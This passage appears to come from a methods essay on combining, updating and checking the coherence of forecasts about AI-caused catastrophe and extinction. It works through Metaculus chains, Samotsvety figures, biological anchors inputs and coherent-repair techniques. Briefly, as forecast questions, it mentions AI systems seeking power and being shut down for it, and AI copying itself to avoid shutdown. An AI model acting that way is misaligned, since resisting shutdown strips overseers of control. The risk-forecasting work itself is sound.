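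Probability beyond a forecast's last date is easy to lose in the same way. The Metaculus question about superintelligence accepts delays of up to 600 months. In an earlier reading, Metaculus users gave a 12.1% probability to a longer delay and 75% to one of ten years or less. Dropping the 12.1% and rescaling the rest to 100% would turn the 75% into 85%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) avoids this by assigning all probability beyond its 60-year cut-off to "never", which leaves the probability for every earlier date unchanged.

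### Bringing an old distribution up to date

An old distribution includes years that have since passed without the event. If F is the old cumulative distribution and s is today's date, the definition of conditional probability gives

new F(t) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

Suppose an old forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2027, 60% before 2050 and 75% before 2100. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, the probability that it arrives before 2050 is (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 47%. The original 60% is too high, and subtracting the 25% without dividing gives 35%, which is too low. The chance of no AGI before 2100 rises from 25% to 33%.

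When the total probability and the dates come from separate forecasts, both need updating. If the total risk was 6%, with 10% of it before 2027 and 70% before 2050, then 0.6 percentage points have passed by the start of 2027. The new probability of a catastrophe before 2050 is (4.2% − 0.6%) / 99.4%, or 3.6%. Updating only the dates gives a share of 67% and a result of 4.0%, which is too high because it keeps the full 6% even though part of that risk has passed.

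The formula uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* calls this passive learning, and contrasts it with learning from how many breakthroughs occur each year. Passive learning can only move the median date later. But between two readings in 2026, the median for general AI in Anthony's list moved earlier, from February 2033 to November 2030. Renormalising the older forecast would have moved it in the wrong direction, so a fresh forecast is better whenever one exists.

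## Chaining conditional forecasts

When a single bridging probability would be a wild guess, a chain of conditional forecasts can break it into smaller steps that people have already forecast. The product rule works for any number of events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier events having happened. Metaculus users have forecast enough of these probabilities to build two chains, one starting from a global catastrophe and the other from AGI.

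### Multiplying the Ragnarök questions

The three Ragnarök questions fit together because each one supposes a yes to the one before:

P(near-extinction from AI by 2100) = P(global catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | global catastrophe) × P(population falls at least 95% | AI catastrophe)

Early in 2025 the Metaculus community's medians were 33%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying the first two gives a 13.2% probability of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying that by the third gives 6.6% for near-extinction. By the end of October the medians were 35%, 27% and 30%, which lowered the near-extinction estimate to 2.8%.

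With a chain, anyone can see where such a change came from. The probability of a catastrophe hardly moved, but AI's share of it fell by a third, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone fell by 40%. A forecaster who saw nothing in 2025 to suggest that AI catastrophes would be less deadly could go back to the old 50% for that last probability and get 4.7%.

The middle link misses some AI catastrophes if "a global catastrophe" means only the first one. The early 2025 medians imply a 19.8% chance of a catastrophe with another cause, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and an AI catastrophe could still follow. If one did in a tenth of those cases, that would add about 2 percentage points to the 13.2%.

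Estimating the probability of extinction also requires the forecast of a 22% chance of extinction if the population falls below 400 million. Combining this with the October figures gives a 0.6% probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

### Summing over AGI arrival dates

The chain that starts from AGI has a branch for each period in which AGI might arrive, plus one for worlds without it:

P(catastrophe) = sum over periods of [P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in the period)] + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe | no AGI)

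The risks for each period come from Metaculus question 12840. The arrival probabilities in the table and the 1% risk without AGI are invented for illustration.

| AGI arrives | Probability (invented) | Existential risk if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 2030–39 | 40% | 28% | 11.2% |
| 2040–59 | 20% | 16% | 3.2% |
| 2060–99 | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Not before 2100 | 5% | 1% (invented) | 0.05% |
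| All | 100% | | 30.2% |

Half of the total comes from the three years in the top row, and the forecasts for late arrivals hardly matter by comparison. In early 2025 the community gave 12% for AGI in 2040–59 and 8% for 2060–99. Using those older values throughout would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

The 30.2% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, with no deadline in 2050. To answer the target question, suppose that half of the existential risk is a risk of extinction and that 15 of the 20 points for 2040–59 fall in the 2040s. The delays used in the deadline example put all extinctions from AGI of the 2020s before 2050, along with 90% of those from AGI of the 2030s and 60% from AGI of the 2040s. The result is

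0.5 × (30% × 50% × 1 + 40% × 28% × 0.9 + 15% × 16% × 0.6) = 13.3%

Using one average risk for all periods (31.7%, again halved) would have given 11.9%. The average does not account for the fact that the most dangerous arrivals also leave the most time before the deadline.

The 13.3% does not yet include the branch in which AGI is not developed before 2050. If that branch had a probability of 15% and a risk of 2%, it would add 0.3 percentage points.

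Even without that branch, the estimate is 13.3%, more than twenty times the 0.6% from the Ragnarök chain, even though the Ragnarök chain covers fifty more years. Both chains use Metaculus forecasts, so at least one of them must contain a bad link or a bad assumption.

### What the links must have in common

Forecasts can be multiplied only if the condition in one question is the same event as the outcome in the other. Question 12840 defines the arrival of AGI by Barnett's question, so it can be combined with Barnett's date distribution but not with LEAP's. A system might pass Barnett's tests in 2033 but not count as AGI for the LEAP panel until 2050. A chain that used LEAP's dates would then give that system a 16% risk, when the Metaculus forecast for it was 28%.

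The links should also come from people with the same information. Suppose a forecaster responds to the recent shift towards earlier dates on Barnett's question by moving 20 percentage points of arrival probability from the 2030s to the 2020s, but keeps last year's estimates of the risk for each decade. The total risk rises by 4.4 points, which is correct only if the news that made AGI look closer had no bearing on how dangerous it would be. The 50% risk for the 2020s may be too low if AGI looks closer because companies have stopped testing their systems carefully, or too high if progress has been quick and the systems have behaved well.

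Metaculus makes chaining harder because different people answer different questions. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible may skip a question that assumes one, which would leave the last forecast in the chain to people who are more worried.

Finally, the chain must include every path to the outcome, which is why the AGI chain needs its branch for worlds without AGI.

### Early AGI is evidence as well as a cause

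According to the table, the risk is more than three times as high if AGI arrives in 2027–29 as it is if AGI arrives in 2040–59. But worlds where AGI arrives early probably differ from the others in more than timing, so the forecasts don't show that delaying AGI by twenty years would cut the risk by two thirds.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an all-out race between AI companies. In a race, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving early and the risk is 40%, whenever it arrives. Without a race, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and the risk is 10%, again whenever it arrives. The risk given early AGI is then

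(0.5 × 0.8 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10%) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 34%

and the risk given late AGI is 16%. Yet in this example the date has no effect on the risk. A government that delayed AGI without ending the race would change nothing, while one that ended the race would cut the risk from 40% to 10%.

The arrival date of AGI probably affects the risk. A forecaster who answered the same kind of question in 2022 put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived in 2025–30 and 45% if it arrived after 2060, mainly because a longer wait would leave more time for technical safety research. The forecaster was less sure that waiting would help governments and companies cooperate, since by then the leaders of the race might have no interest in safety.

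*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) addresses this causal question: whether we should prefer superintelligent AI to arrive soon or much later to minimise total existential risk. The answer matters for choosing a policy, but for predicting extinction before 2050, the ordinary conditional probability is the right input, whatever the reason for the connection between timing and risk.

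### Why averages should not be multiplied

Suppose half of a crowd gives AGI a 90% chance and extinction a 50% chance if AGI arrives. The other half gives 30% and 1%. Multiplying each half's numbers gives extinction estimates of 45% and 0.3%, which average 22.7%. If we instead average each link before multiplying, we get 60% × 25.5% = 15.3%.

The gap exists because the people who find AGI likely also find it dangerous. In general,

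mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two forecasts rise and fall together across the crowd. Here it is 7.35 percentage points. It can also be negative. If the half that gives AGI a 90% chance were the half that gives extinction a 1% chance, the average estimate would be only 8%, and multiplying the averages would nearly double it.

There is a way to average the second link correctly, which is to weight each person's conditional forecast by the probability they give to the condition:

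(0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 1%) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 37.8%

Multiplying this by 60% gives the right answer, 22.7%. The weighting also makes sense as a way of learning from events. If AGI arrived, the people who had thought it likely would deserve more credit, so their views on what happens next should count for more.

Published forecasts are usually medians, and multiplying medians is as unreliable as dividing them to get a severity ratio. Suppose one person gives the two links probabilities of 90% and 10%, a second gives 50% and 50%, and a third gives 10% and 90%. The median for each link is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%, but the individual products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Medians also may not add up across branches. If three people are each certain that AGI will arrive in a different decade, the median probability for each of those decades is zero.

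The choice between medians and means matters more for some links in a chain than for others. When 368 people had forecast whether AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, Metaculus showed a median of 35.0% and a mean of 40.2%. For near-extinction after a climate catastrophe, with 188 forecasters, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 6.6%. In a chain that ended with the climate link, using that link's mean instead of its median would make the final probability more than six times as high.

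The best solution is to compute the whole chain separately for each person and combine only the final answers, which avoids averaging errors within the chain. The 2022 forecaster with the 60% and 45% risks also gave a probability for each arrival period. Weighting the risks by these probabilities gives a total of 50.45%, which can be checked against the same person's direct estimate of about 50%.

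Platforms seldom publish individual forecasts, but quartiles can give a rough idea of how much the correlation between a person's answers matters. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasts ran from 14% to 52% for a global catastrophe, from 15% to 75% for AI as the cause, and from 15% to 87.5% for near-extinction. Suppose that on each question a quarter of the crowd is at the lower quartile, half at the median and a quarter at the upper quartile. If people's positions on the three questions are unrelated, the average risk of near-extinction is 7.1%. If each person holds the same position on all three, it is 11.9%. Multiplying the medians gave 6.6%, so a forecaster who relies on that figure should at least mention that the crowd's average could be nearly twice as high.

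Individual forecasts matter less when people mostly agree on one of the links. If everyone gave AGI a 90% chance, the covariance would be zero, no matter how much they disagreed about extinction.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

In 2022, eleven members of the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 38% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The team also gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100.

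These two forecasts can't be multiplied directly because their dates don't match. Multiplying 32% by 38% gives 12%, but this combines the probability of AGI by 2042 with the risk of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. If earlier AGI is more dangerous, 38% is too low for AGI by 2042. The calculation needs the probability of AGI by 2070, which is about 56% assuming a constant hazard between 2042 and 2100. Multiplying that by 38% gives a 21% probability of AGI by 2070 followed by an existential catastrophe.

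Many people in Samotsvety had ties to effective altruism, where concern about AI risk is common. To check whether this had raised the results, the team reported separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Their conditional risk was 23%, and they gave AGI a 26% chance within twenty years and 77% by 2100. The same interpolation gives them 58% for AGI by 2070 and 13% for the chain. The two groups had almost the same expectations about AGI by 2070, so nearly all of the difference between 21% and 13% comes from how dangerous they thought AGI would be. Five people are too few to show that the movement caused the difference.

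Samotsvety combined its forecasts separately for each question, dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Someone with an extreme answer on AGI dates might be excluded from that question but still counted on the risk question, so the chain's 21% isn't the forecast of any fixed group of people. Combining the questions separately also loses the correlation between each person's answers, which could be large when answers are as far apart as 4% and 98%.

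### Feeding forecasts into a model of computing power

Another kind of chain feeds people's forecasts into someone else's model. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the biological anchors model of when transformative AI might arrive. It starts with a probability distribution for how much computation training such a system would need with 2020 methods. It then estimates how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount, how quickly computation will get cheaper, and how much a developer will spend on one training run. From these, it calculates the probability that a developer can afford the necessary computation by a given year.

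The 2022 tournament had included questions about similar quantities. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each key question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
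| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Differences in growth rates compound. Over 25 years, falling prices and rising spending would together multiply affordable computation by about a million at Cotra's rates, but by only about 540 at the superforecasters'. (This ignores Cotra's cap on spending as a share of the economy.) With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

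With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about 35% for 2070, but their own median forecast for transformative AI by then was 3.75%. If transformative AI required the computation in Cotra's model, these two figures would imply only an 11% chance of getting it by 2070, even if the computation was affordable by then.

A likelier explanation is that the superforecasters didn't accept the rest of the model. Its distribution for the computation required was Cotra's, and nobody in the tournament had forecast it. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that the superforecasters would have agreed with it, and warns against reading the output as their overall view. The follow-up survey's definition of transformative AI was also demanding. Hadshar found in the tournament's results that the superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could pass a set of four tests was 2060. The model's 2090 is thirty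 years later than this direct forecast, but it implies much faster AI progress than the 3.75% does.

The inputs also didn't exactly match what the calculation needed. Tournament participants forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The figure for algorithmic progress came from forecasts of one image-recognition task up to 2030, which the calculation extended to 2100. By 2023, the most expensive training run had cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. A chain can extrapolate from an outdated input for decades, so each input needs checking against what has happened since it was forecast.

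The same difficulty arises with other models. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared the tournament's forecasts with the default inputs to an Epoch AI timelines model, and again found substantial differences on algorithmic progress and investment. Putting forecasts into a model shows what the model implies given those inputs, which is the forecasters' own answer only if they accept the model.

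### How near-term events would change long-run forecasts

A forecaster can also start with the distant outcome and look for earlier events that would make it more or less likely. McCaslin and colleagues built conditional trees this way for AI-caused human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of 75 questions drawn from interviews. The researchers chose 13 of these for a longer survey, where the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each.

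The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a person's estimate of the probability of extinction. Even an event that would greatly change the estimate scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. In this small sample, the questions about events up to 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

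The table shows the average probability of three of the events and the relative risk for each. The relative risk is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the probability of extinction before anyone knows whether it will happen.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 16%, risk × 13.4 | 37%, risk × 1.9 |
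| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power | 38%, risk × 2.4 | 54%, risk × 1.4 |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 34%, risk × 0.8 | 46%, risk × 1.5 |

The event in the last row, having no AGI that does what people want, sounds bad, and the experts raised their estimates of extinction when they assumed it. The superforecasters lowered theirs, perhaps because they took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

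The averages in the top row are inconsistent, because a 16% chance of an event that multiplies the risk by 13.4 would account for 2.1 times the total risk. The survey had checked each person's answers for this error, so the problem comes from the averaging. One superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven gave the event a mean probability of 18%, and on average their estimates of extinction risk didn't change if it happened. In the first person's forecast, the event accounts for 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk, which adds about 0.006 points to the group's average. Multiplying the group's average probability of the event by its average risk given the event makes the same person's 10% add 0.2 points, more than thirty times as much.

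The Forecasting Research Institute used near-term questions to investigate disagreement in its adversarial collaboration, the 22-person study mentioned earlier. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had eleven domain experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their forecasts of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 barely converged, rising from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group and falling from 25% to 20% in the concerned group.

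Splitting these forecasts into steps helps show where the two groups disagree. The median probability that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. If an AI catastrophe requires such systems, the implied risk given their arrival is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Better forecasts of whether such systems will arrive this century would therefore barely narrow the gap between the groups' risk estimates. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

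Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about events after 2030.

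Several warning signs together might narrow the gap more than one would, but the collaboration didn't ask how the signs were related. Two signs that each double a 1% risk could together raise it to about 4%, or to only close to 2% if they are symptoms of the same problem. The institute acknowledged that it therefore didn't know how people would respond to combinations of signs.

McCaslin and colleagues did ask seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four events. Each person assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the sixteen possible combinations of events happening or not, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. On average, the risk was 0.94%. It rose to 10.7 times that if all four events happened and fell to 0.3 times if none did. Multiplying the relative risks from the earlier survey would have given a factor of about 1,400, and so a probability of extinction of more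 than 1,300%. A few extreme answers inflate those relative risks, but even without them, the four events are related and can't be treated as independent evidence. In this survey, the researchers averaged the scenarios' probabilities and risks separately, which discards the correlation between them.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

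Yudkowsky sees three sources of error. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget that an outcome can happen without some of the stages. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, which can make the combined probability much too low when there are many stages. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, whereas ten at 99% give 90%.

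One bad forecast doesn't show that the method is biased, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen people will ever be revived. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepted that people can misuse the method but defended estimating stage by stage. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

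Forecasters can underestimate the probability of a chain of events if they forget to update on the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Suppose each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance under a pessimistic theory about AI and a 30% chance under an optimistic one, and we think the theories equally likely. Each step taken alone then has a 60% chance. Multiplying four of those gives 13%, but the right answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. Each step that happens is evidence for the pessimistic theory, so the correct conditional probabilities rise along the chain, from 60% for the first step to 75%, 84% and 88% for the next three.

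Forecasters can add missing paths with the law of total probability, as in the AGI chain. Missing paths may matter less for AI than the correlations, since some of the usual steps, such as somebody building a dangerous system, are nearly necessary for disaster.

Listing many alternative paths can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent paths to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, and a worried forecaster can keep raising the total by adding more paths. If all ten depend on the same failure of human control, the total could be as low as 10%.

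## Finding and repairing contradictions between sources

The two Metaculus chains put the probability of extinction from AI at 13.3% before 2050 and 0.6% before 2100, which can't both be right. The AGI chain's 13.3% depends on a made-up assumption that half of the existential risk is extinction risk, but that share would have to fall to about 2% to bring the estimate down to 0.6%. The Metaculus forecasts themselves may therefore conflict, and it is better to discover that before building a chain on them.

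### Real contradictions and apparent ones

Many forecasts that seem to contradict each other are consistent because they are about different events. At one time, for example, Metaculus users gave human extinction before 2100 a 0.3% probability. Their forecasts on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% probability of near-extinction by the same date, or 3.66% with the site's weighting by track record. On Metaculus question 12840, their estimates of existential risk from AGI ranged from 9.3% to 50%, depending on when AGI arrives.

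The table shows tests of these forecasts in pairs, and of three other pairs. With an assumed 90% chance of AGI before 2100, the existential risk from AGI is at least 8.4%.

| Forecasts | Can both be true? | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction 0.3%, near-extinction 12.16% | Yes | Only 2.5% of near-extinctions kill everyone by 2100 |
| Extinction 0.3%, near-extinction 3.66% | Yes | Only 8% of near-extinctions kill everyone by 2100 |
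| Near-extinction 12.16%, near-extinction 3.66% | No | – |
| Extinction 0.3%, existential risk from AGI at least 8.4% | Yes | At least 96% of these existential catastrophes leave survivors in 2100 |
| Near-extinction 3.66%, existential risk from AGI at least 8.4% | Yes | More than half of these existential catastrophes aren't near-extinctions by 2100 |
| Extinction from any cause 1%, AI reduces the population below 5,000 2% (Metaculus, autumn 2025) | Yes | At least half of these collapses leave survivors in 2100 |
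| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people 56%, at least 1,000 people 55% (Manifold) | No | – |
| Catastrophe from uncontrollable AI rated likelier than catastrophe from AI in general (survey, 2023) | No | – |

The two values for near-extinction conflict only because they both answer the same question. A forecaster should use one weighting method for every question, since mixing methods creates differences that don't reflect real disagreement.

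The Manifold pair violates the nesting rule, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Both markets, which covered disasters before 2029, had fewer than 15 traders, so a single small bet could have reversed their order. In the survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They gave a higher probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, even though that is one way future AI advances could cause it.

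The other pairs are possible but hard to reconcile. The 2% for AI can exceed the 1% for extinction from all causes because the AI question also counts outcomes with a few thousand survivors. But for both figures to hold, at least half of these groups of survivors would have to last until 2100, and estimates of the smallest wild population that can sustain itself have a median of about 4,200 across species.

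Two forecasts that are hard to reconcile can come close to contradicting each other once a third is added. Metaculus users later gave a 22% chance of extinction if the population falls below 400 million. Multiplying this by the 12.16% implies a 2.7% risk of extinction, nine times the 0.3% forecast for extinction by 2100. The question allows twenty years for the last deaths, so some of these extinctions would come after 2100, but reconciling the forecasts would require eight in nine to come that late, which is surely too many.

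### Tests for coherence

Apart from nesting, the simplest test is to add up the probabilities of an event's separate causes. If the causes exclude each other and cover every case, the sum must equal the event's total probability. Global catastrophes don't exclude each other, so the total only has to lie between the largest single risk and the sum. In September 2023, the weighted Metaculus figures for separate causes, including a category for other risks, added up to 12.7%, and the largest was AI's 6.16%. A forecast for all causes with the same date and weighting should have been between those two numbers. The community's forecast for all causes was 33% in early 2025, but because the date and weighting method were different, this doesn't prove that anyone was incoherent.

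Another test is the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to lie between its probability if some second event happens and its probability if that event doesn't. Manifold's forecasts of extinction from AI were 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power and 13% if nobody does. Its ordinary, unconditional forecasts were 12–13%, which fits only if such a shutdown has almost no chance of happening. The superforecasters who worked with McCaslin gave the shutdown a 38% chance, which would make the overall risk about 25%. The conditional market had only two traders, so its 45% is the first number to distrust.

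Two forecasts often come with no information about how their events are related. The Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the range that remains possible:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose one forecast gives a probability of 0.8 that AGI arrives before 2050, and another gives 0.3 that a war between great powers starts by then. The probability of both is at most 0.3, because both can't be likelier than the war alone. It is at least 0.1, because the probability of no AGI is 0.2, so a war without AGI can account for at most 0.2 of the war's 0.3. If the events are independent, the joint probability is 0.24, but without evidence of independence, it could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. A published forecast for both events contradicts the other two forecasts if it falls outside this range, as 0.05 would.

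The bounds are less useful for rare events. If two events have probabilities of 5% and 2%, the bounds allow the probability of both happening to be anything from zero to 2%, while assuming independence gives 0.1%.

### Testing many forecasts at once

Checking forecasts two at a time can miss a contradiction. If one forecast gives a 40% chance that AGI first arrives in the 2020s, another gives 40% for the 2030s, and a third gives 40% for the 2040s, any two are consistent, but all three can't be correct because the probabilities add up to 120%.

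Linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints, can test all the forecasts together for contradictions. The forecaster first lists every combination of answers that logic allows. For AGI and the war there are four: both happen, neither happens, only AGI arrives, or only the war happens. Each combination has an unknown probability that can't be negative, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Each published forecast becomes an equation. An 80% forecast for AGI, for example, means that the probabilities of the two combinations in which AGI arrives must sum to 0.8. A conditional forecast that the war has a 25% chance given AGI means that the probability of both must equal 0.25 times the probability of AGI.

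A computer then looks for probabilities that satisfy every equation. If there are none, the forecasts are incoherent. Otherwise, it finds the smallest and largest probability the target event could have. With only the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3, the result is the Fréchet range. Adding a forecast of 0.9 that at least one of the two events happens leaves only one possible probability that both happen, 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.2.

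The number of possible combinations of answers can double with each new yes-or-no question, so ten unrelated questions have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Nested questions have far fewer. For example, questions about catastrophe, near-extinction and extinction have only four combinations, because each outcome requires the milder ones.

The same method can measure how large a contradiction is, by treating the forecasts as betting prices. At the Manifold prices, a trader could buy Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and No on 10,000 deaths for 44 cents. At least one of the two always pays a dollar, so the trader makes at least one cent. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the prices are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar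 of bets. To make the forecasts coherent, at least one must move by this amount or more, and none needs to move further. For the Manifold pair, the amount is half a percentage point.

### Where contradictions come from

Averaging coherent forecasts can produce incoherent ones when different people answer different questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with three people and two events, p and q. Alice gives p 75% and q 20%. Bob gives p 60% and both events together 40%. Chris gives zero to q and to both together. Each person's forecasts are coherent, but the average for q is 10% and the average for both together is 20%, even though both together can't be more likely than q alone. The same thing could easily happen on Metaculus, where 44 people had answered the question about extinction after a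 collapse and about 1,700 had answered the one about extinction from any cause.

Outdated forecasts cause similar problems. If news raises everyone's estimate of AI risk, forecasts on questions that people revisit will change before forecasts on questions they have forgotten, and the two may conflict until people update the older ones.

Other contradictions come from careless reading or from the way people judge likelihood. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people, experts included, rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. This may have happened in the 2023 survey, where "inability to control" AI suggests a definite story, unlike "AI advances".

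Traders in a betting market should remove contradictions by profiting from them, but only if the profit is worth the effort. The Manifold bet would have earned about 1% in play money over roughly four years. Real money gives traders a stronger incentive, but some contradictions remain. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) found contradictions on Polymarket both within single markets, where the prices of all the outcomes should sum to a dollar, and between related ones. For instance, a team's chance of winning by two goals shouldn't exceed its chance of winning. Traders made an estimated $40 million from such contradictions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. These trades carry some risk, because one half may go through and the other fail. Traders have even less reason to correct prices in markets on extinction, because the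 winners may not live to collect.

### The closest coherent forecasts

Rereading the criteria and collecting fresh numbers will remove some contradictions. For the rest there is a mechanical repair, the coherent approximation principle, which Osherson and Vardi proposed for panels of experts. It replaces the published forecasts q with the coherent set of forecasts p that is closest to them, by minimising

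sum over questions of [weight × (p − q)²]

For the Manifold pair, at least 10,000 deaths can't be likelier than at least 1,000. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to the same value. With equal weights, that value is 55.5%, the x that minimises (x − 55)² + (x − 56)². The result is coherent but somewhat implausible, because it gives no chance that the worst AI disaster kills between 1,000 and 9,999 people.

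Suppose forecasters give a 3% probability to extinction from AI, 1% to extinction from all other causes, and 2.5% to extinction from any cause. Leaving aside joint causes, the first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 4%, which is 1.5 percentage points higher.

| Extinction from | Published | Equal weights | Total counts double | Equal weights, log-odds method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
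| AI | 3% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| All other causes | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Any cause | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

With equal weights, each forecast moves by 0.5 points. If the forecast for any one cause gets double weight, it moves by 0.3 points and the others each move by 0.6.

The weights are a matter of judgment. Predd and colleagues weight each question by the number of people who answered it. By that rule, the Metaculus question on extinction from any cause would get about 22 times the weight of the one on AI and a population below 5,000. But many of the forecasts on the extinction question may be years old, so a forecaster could reasonably give it much less weight.

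The choice of distance matters too, especially for small probabilities. In the example, minimising squared differences halves the risk from other causes but cuts the AI risk by only a sixth. Hess and Levine (2024) also consider a distance that matches the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. Here it moves all three log odds by the same amount, so each probability changes by roughly a fifth to a quarter of its value (last column). They prove that the closest coherent set is unique for both distances.

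Mechanical repair is a poor way to resolve the contradiction between the two Metaculus chains. With equal weights, it would set both to about 7%, which neither chain supports. The forecaster should instead look for the faulty link.

### Whether repair improves accuracy

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that any incoherent set of forecasts can be repaired to get a better total score whatever happens. The result holds for every scoring rule that rewards honesty, including the Brier score. The gain can be small. For the Manifold pair, repair lowers the total penalty from 0.3961 to 0.39605 if the worst AI disaster kills more than 10,000 people, and from 0.5161 to 0.50605 if it kills 5,000.

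The guarantee covers the total, so a single forecast can still get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the candidate winning by at least 5%. Repair changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, repair makes the first forecast worse, because it was already correct. The guarantee is therefore less useful to someone who wants to answer only one question, because all the improvement might be in the forecasts for other questions.

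Experiments with people have mostly been encouraging. Predd and colleagues used five data sets in which 160 people gave probabilities for 34 events each, on topics such as share prices, basketball games and Houston property. Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the average Brier score across the data sets from 0.267 to 0.232. Repairing the whole panel's forecasts together lowered it to 0.209, while simple averaging gave 0.225. However, joint repair did worse than separate repair in four of the five data sets on a second measure, the gap between the average probabilities given to events that happened and to events that didn't.

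Some researchers also give more weight to people who contradict themselves less. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting people by their likely credibility improved on unweighted repair for nearly half a million forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, repair and weighting together beat a simple average by up to 30%. But in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, particularly when it strongly favoured the most coherent people. They also found that coherence on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on another. This is a reason to be cautious about weighting AI risk forecasts by coherence, since the available evidence of coherence may come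 from questions about elections or general knowledge.

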